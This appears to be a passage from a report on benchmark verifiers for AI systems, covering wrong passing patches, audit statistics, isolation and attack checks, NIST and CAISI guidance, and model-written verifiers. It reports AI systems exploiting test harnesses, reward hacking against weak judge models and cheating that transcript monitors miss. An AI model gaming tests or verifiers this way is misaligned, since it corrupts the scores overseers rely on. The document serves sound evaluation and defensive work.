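METR's result is compatible with the PatchDiff study's estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, because the PatchDiff study tested whether patches behaved correctly, while METR asked whether maintainers would merge them. Suppose reviewers reject 50 of 100 passing patches, 12 because they don't fix the bug, 8 because they break other code and 30 because of poor style. If a correct patch is one that fixes the bug and breaks nothing else, 20% of the passing patches are wrong. The figure is 50% only if poor style also makes a patch wrong.

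The maintainers could find specific verifier mistakes because they read the same patches that the tests had accepted. Epoch AI's staff graded separate work, so the 17-point gap doesn't show that any particular benchmark verdict was wrong. To establish that false positives had inflated GPT-6.2 Astra's index score, someone would have to re-grade both models' passing answers on those benchmarks and find that a larger share of Astra's were wrong.

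### Cost and errors of human review

Human review is expensive. The Erdős evaluation could have cost up to $102,000 in computing ($300 for each of five systems on each of 68 problems), but checking the proofs in Lean cost almost nothing. For METR, reviewing was the hard part because the reviewers had to know each project well. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

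Small samples also affect the corrections for human error. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate behind METR's 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. If the maintainers accept 40% of the passing AI patches, dividing by 0.68 gives an adjusted rate of 59%, but dividing by other rates in that range gives anything from 50% to 74%. METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty.

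The adjustment also treats the maintainers as a verifier with a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of 0. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a 40% acceptance rate would mean that 52% of the patches were good, not 59%. Such mistakes are plausible, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and METR had told them that the patches had passed tests. The human patches show only how often maintainers reject acceptable work. METR would have had to mix in patches with known faults to measure how often they accept bad work.

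Some maintainers may have recognised the old human patches and approved them for that reason. This would have raised the 68% baseline and made the AI patches look worse by comparison. Using AI models as reviewers would avoid much of the cost, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

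## The checks a verifier should pass before its scores are used

Reviewing every answer by hand would take too much work for most benchmarks, and each easier method misses some kinds of fault, so evaluators need to combine several. The checks below mostly run from least to most work. Checks that may lead to repairs come before those that measure error rates, because a repair makes earlier measurements out of date.

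| Step | Failure it detects | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specify the task, including what counts as correct and which tools and sources the system may use | Hidden or contradictory requirements | Whether the verifier follows the specification |
| 2. Run reference, null and known-wrong answers | Broken setups, tasks that pass without work, missing checks | Wrong answers that nobody thought to construct |
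| 3. Isolate the verifier | Tampering, answers within the system's reach | Weak tests, which accept wrong answers without any tampering |
| 4. Attack it, repair it, attack again | Exploitable errors | Exploits that a stronger or better-informed attacker would find |
| 5. Re-grade a random sample of current passes | False positives that the current system produces | Rare errors, and any that the oracle shares |
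| 6. Read transcripts | Copied answers, exploits, broken rules | Memorised answers, honest mistakes, cheating that the monitor misses |
| 7. Apply an independent verifier to all the answers | Gains that depend on quirks of the original verifier | Errors that both verifiers share, solution contamination |
| 8. Repeat when the system or the optimisation pressure changes | Error rates that have moved | The next change |

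### Before the first evaluation

Vague rules can lead two evaluators to run different tests under the same name. NIST's CAISI gave models internet access on SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators did not, and it discovered the difference only by reading the others' transcripts. Under its CVE-Bench instructions, crashing the server without using the intended vulnerability now counts as a failure. CAISI also relaxed an overly strict rule, so models may now download the target's source code, as human researchers would. Clearer rules reduced false alarms in its transcript reviews.

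A verifier should accept the reference answer and reject a null one, but near misses are a more informative test. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built near misses for 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, by removing one step from the reference sequence of actions or slightly changing one value. They also added harmless steps, such as an extra lookup, to check that the verifier still accepted a correct run.

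The verifier gave the right verdict every time on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the null run, which does nothing, but caught only 53% of the near misses on average. On the remaining 24, the correct course is to leave the database unchanged, so the null run passes the database check, and it got full marks on 23 of them.

The known answers should also reveal when the verifier is damaged. Zhang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified by deleting one of the verifier's checks and requiring the verdict on at least one answer to change. They also ran everything three times, which is useful with judge models because their verdicts can be inconsistent. The judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given the same input twice.

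Passing these tests establishes fairly little. On 138 of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the verifier rejected an empty patch and, wherever the researchers could make one, a copy of the developers' patch with a line missing. Yet a single file can defeat that benchmark's harness on almost every task. Failing the tests doesn't prove that existing scores are wrong either. On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the verifier gave full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed, but Rajan had found that fewer than 1% of leading models' passing patches on that benchmark were wrong.

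The next check is isolation, because repairs work much better with it. Wang and colleagues recommend running the scoring code outside the agent's container and copying the agent's files out before inspecting them. The verifier should never execute text that the agent supplied. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, models had legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading documentation, so CAISI lets them install packages and visit approved sites.

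Attackers should have the verifier's code, since secrecy can make a weak verifier look sound. Evaluators should also rerun the reference answers and near misses after every repair, because repairs can be faulty too. Gupta and Joshi cite an early version of Rajan's study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference patch. Testing repairs need not cost much, since an automatic loop in the same study that tested its repairs in a container fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

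### Once a system has given answers

Even if an audit of the previous system found nothing wrong, the 3/n bound from that audit doesn't carry over to a new system, so the auditors need a new random sample of passes. They should also sample some rejected answers, because a change in the true positive rate can produce a gain too.

NIST recommends reviewing transcripts first with models that flag too much, such as every web search, and then having people remove the false alarms. CAISI's reviewer models became more reliable when they were given the intended solution, whether the attempt had passed, and examples of behaviour they should not flag. These measures don't show how much cheating the models miss, so evaluators should also test them on known cases.

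An independent verifier is usually less accurate than the oracle used for re-grading, but it takes little enough compute to run on every answer from both versions of a system. During training, it can run at every checkpoint, and a growing gap between its rewards and the training verifier's is a warning.

The checks should be repeated when there is a new model, new tools, a larger number of attempts, further training or a leak of the verifier's code, because each can change which wrong answers the verifier receives. An error rate measured at the start of training can be badly out of date by the end. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge model rewarded medical answers for meeting a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

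### Correcting a gain for wrong passes

Suppose a new version of a system raises its score from 60% to 70%. Auditors re-grade 200 random passes from each version and find that 10 were wrong for the old version and 24 for the new one. The corrected score is S × (1 − a), where S is the original score and a is the share of audited passes that were wrong. Its standard error from an audit of n passes is S × √(a(1 − a)/n).

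| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 70% |
| Wrong share of audited passes | 5% | 12% |
| Corrected score | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Standard error from the audit | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |

The corrected gain is 4.6 points. The two standard errors combine to about 1.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.6 points, so the real gain could plausibly be from 1 to 8 points. The other 5.4 points of the original gain come from wrong answers that passed. Out of 100 tasks, the old version gave 43 wrong answers, of which 3 passed, and the new version gave 38.4, of which 8.4 passed, so the false positive rate rose from about 7% to 22%. The auditors should look for a common trick among the new version's 24 wrong passes.

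This calculation assumes that the auditors' verdicts are right and that errors in different answers are independent. It counts copied and memorised answers as correct. It also treats the two scores as exact, although they would change somewhat on another set of tasks. If each version had attempted its own random sample of 2,000 tasks, including that variation would widen the margin from 3.6 to 4.5 points.

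The calculation also ignores wrongly rejected answers, which can matter just as much. If 10% of the old version's rejected answers were correct but in the wrong format, and the new version has learned the right format, the old version's true success rate would be 61.0% and the gain would shrink to 0.6 points.

### What published guidance covers

Several published recommendations overlap with these steps. Wang and colleagues' Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. CAISI based its practices on its search for cheating in its own evaluations. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey ends with a table of what training studies should report. Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a norm for anyone who publishes scores.

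| Guidance | Main contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Eval Checklist | Isolation, safe handling of the agent's output, judge models, a null agent, attacks before release | Reference answers, re-grading of real passes, transcripts |
| CAISI's practices | Clear rules, limits on internet access, transcript review, sharing of transcripts | Error rates of the verifier, honest mistakes that pass |
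| Gupta and Joshi's reporting table | False positive and false negative rates at the start and end of training, an oracle's reward, control runs with random rewards | Isolation of the harness, transcript review |
| Ganhotra's audit trail | Results of manual review, hidden requirements, leakage checks, uncertainty, a second score on any cleaner subset | Attacks on the verifier, a new audit for each system |

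Wang and colleagues, like CAISI, want the answers and scoring files kept out of the agent's reach and internet access restricted to what the task needs. CAISI, Gupta and Joshi, and Ganhotra agree that evaluators should publish much more than a score. The checklist, CAISI's practices and the survey's table set no maximum error rate, so an evaluator could follow any of them in full and still have to decide whether 12% wrong passes is too many.

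The checklist is meant for people designing a benchmark, who have no passing solutions to re-grade yet, so it makes sense that it leaves out re-grading. But a developer who relied on it alone would have no check for a patch like the SymPy one, which passes the tests without exploiting them but is still wrong. Gupta and Joshi recommend adversarial probes only for verifiers that are models, although test suites also have errors that can be exploited.

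NIST has also drafted broader guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. In July, evaluation bodies from ten governments built on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). They recommend comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample, and keeping logs of the judge model as well as the tested one. They also warn that automation favours abilities that are easy to score. Their document doesn't cover adversarial testing or agent tasks, where many of the known exploits are.

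Two other NIST documents address different questions. NIST AI 800-3 presents statistical models for measuring the uncertainty in benchmark scores, which NIST illustrates with 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Better statistics don't correct a verifier's wrong verdicts. With unlimited tasks, the raw gain in the worked example would be measured very precisely as 10 points, but more than half of it would still be false. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the newer draft, which concerns uplift, or how much an AI system improves what people can do.

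### Secret tests and outside audits

NIST launched an AI evaluation programme in July 2026. It grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that testing models on data they have not seen in advance should give a more objective assessment than public benchmarks do.

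The drawback is that outsiders can't find faults in what they can't see. SWE-bench hosts the logs of submitted runs, and NIST points out that these let other people measure how much the git history loophole had affected the leaderboard. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for its Expert-SWE (Internal) benchmark. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% on it for GPT-5.5, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how it had vetted them. Even OpenAI's audits of public benchmarks were only partly open. It did not publish which of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks it had judged broken, so other developers can't calculate a score on the sound ones.

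One compromise is to publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest secret, as CAISI suggests. Outsiders can then estimate the verifier's error rate from the public transcripts. The estimate applies to the secret tasks only while systems behave the same way on both sets, which may change once developers train on the public tasks. An auditor with confidential access to everything would avoid this problem, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

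Hiding an answer key prevents copying, but a system can still find flaws in a verifier's hidden code by trial and error, especially during training. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep some tasks private, but much less reason to stop outsiders from trying to break the verifier.

### Strictness

Making a verifier stricter usually lowers both its false positive rate (FPR) and its true positive rate (TPR). Suppose a system gets 30 of 100 tasks right. A strict verifier with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.01 passes about 19 answers, of which 4% are wrong. A lenient one with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.15 passes 39, of which 27% are wrong. Yet the lenient verifier has the higher J (TPR minus FPR), 0.80 against 0.59.

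Gupta and Joshi report that researchers disagree about which of these to prefer for training. Some advise minimising wrong passes, and others advise maximising J. The better choice depends on whether a model can exploit the verifier's errors. If the errors are random, the lenient verifier gives the stronger training signal. If a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that pass, an FPR of 0.15 may rise during training.

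In a benchmark, a verifier's strictness is a problem when it affects systems unequally. A verifier that rejects unusual but correct answers favours whichever system writes in the expected style. Designers can reduce this problem by checking the outcome more thoroughly while accepting any valid way of reaching it, and by testing the verifier on correct answers in different forms.

### Verifiers written by models

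If an expert needs 15 minutes to re-grade each answer, auditing the 400 passes in the worked example takes 100 hours, and halving the 3.6-point margin of error takes four times as long. Writing verifiers is also slow, and many tasks from real work don't have one.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, try to automate the writing of verifiers with Veritas. They give a coding agent the task and its initial environment, but no reference solution, tests or answers. They also give it a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine principles for writing verifiers. One principle is that an answer must fail if it only claims success.

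In one scientific task, an agent writes a method for finding damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment comes with a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. When the same coding agent wrote a verifier without these additions, that verifier checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three known points and rejected the placeholder.

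Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers with the official ones, after removing tasks and answers on which they had found the official verdict to be unreliable. All the coding agents used the same model, GLM-5.2. Agreement is again Cohen's kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error:

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven other coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
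| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its leads are small and mostly rest on single runs. On τ²-bench, two runs of another agent differed by 0.08, which is more than Veritas's lead there. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

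The main weakness of the Veritas verifiers is that they are too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected 97% of null runs and 89% of the cut or corrupted answers that the official tests rejected, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Few of the rejections came from missing verdicts. Official verifiers tend to be too lenient instead. In an audit of the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the suspected faults that survived review made a verifier too lenient and 29 made one too strict.

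A generated verifier could serve as an independent check on an official one, with people reviewing the cases where the two disagree. On Terminal-Bench this would save little work, because people would need to review more than half of the correct passes. Zhang and colleagues also have not tested whether a model trained on these verifiers improves or learns to exploit them. For now, generated verifiers need the same checks as any others.

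### How much checking each use needs

Ranking two systems whose scores are far apart requires the least checking. In the worked example, the new version would fall behind the old one only if more than 18.6% of its passes were wrong. The audit found that 12% were wrong, with a 95% upper limit of about 16.5%, so the order is fairly secure, but the size of the gain is not. Measuring how fast systems are improving would require a larger audit. If the lead were only one or two points, even the order would be uncertain.

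A trick that appears in one answer out of a thousand hardly affects a ranking, but training can reinforce it until most answers use it. For training, isolation and repeated attacks therefore matter more than a precise error rate on ordinary answers, and developers need an independent verifier throughout the run. They can tolerate more random rejections of correct answers, because these mostly slow learning.

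Safety decisions need the strongest evidence, and the most dangerous kind of error depends on the claim. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. When it audited SWE-bench Pro, it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. If a developer wants to show that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, false negatives are the danger, because a verifier that rejects half of the successful attacks makes the model look half as capable. Overly strict limits on tools or internet access can also hide an ability. False positives are the danger when the developer wants to show that a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

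Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities should therefore re-grade failures at least as carefully as passes. The re-graders should be independent of the developer, which has an interest in the result. Some of these requirements are already in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold both within the test and outside it.
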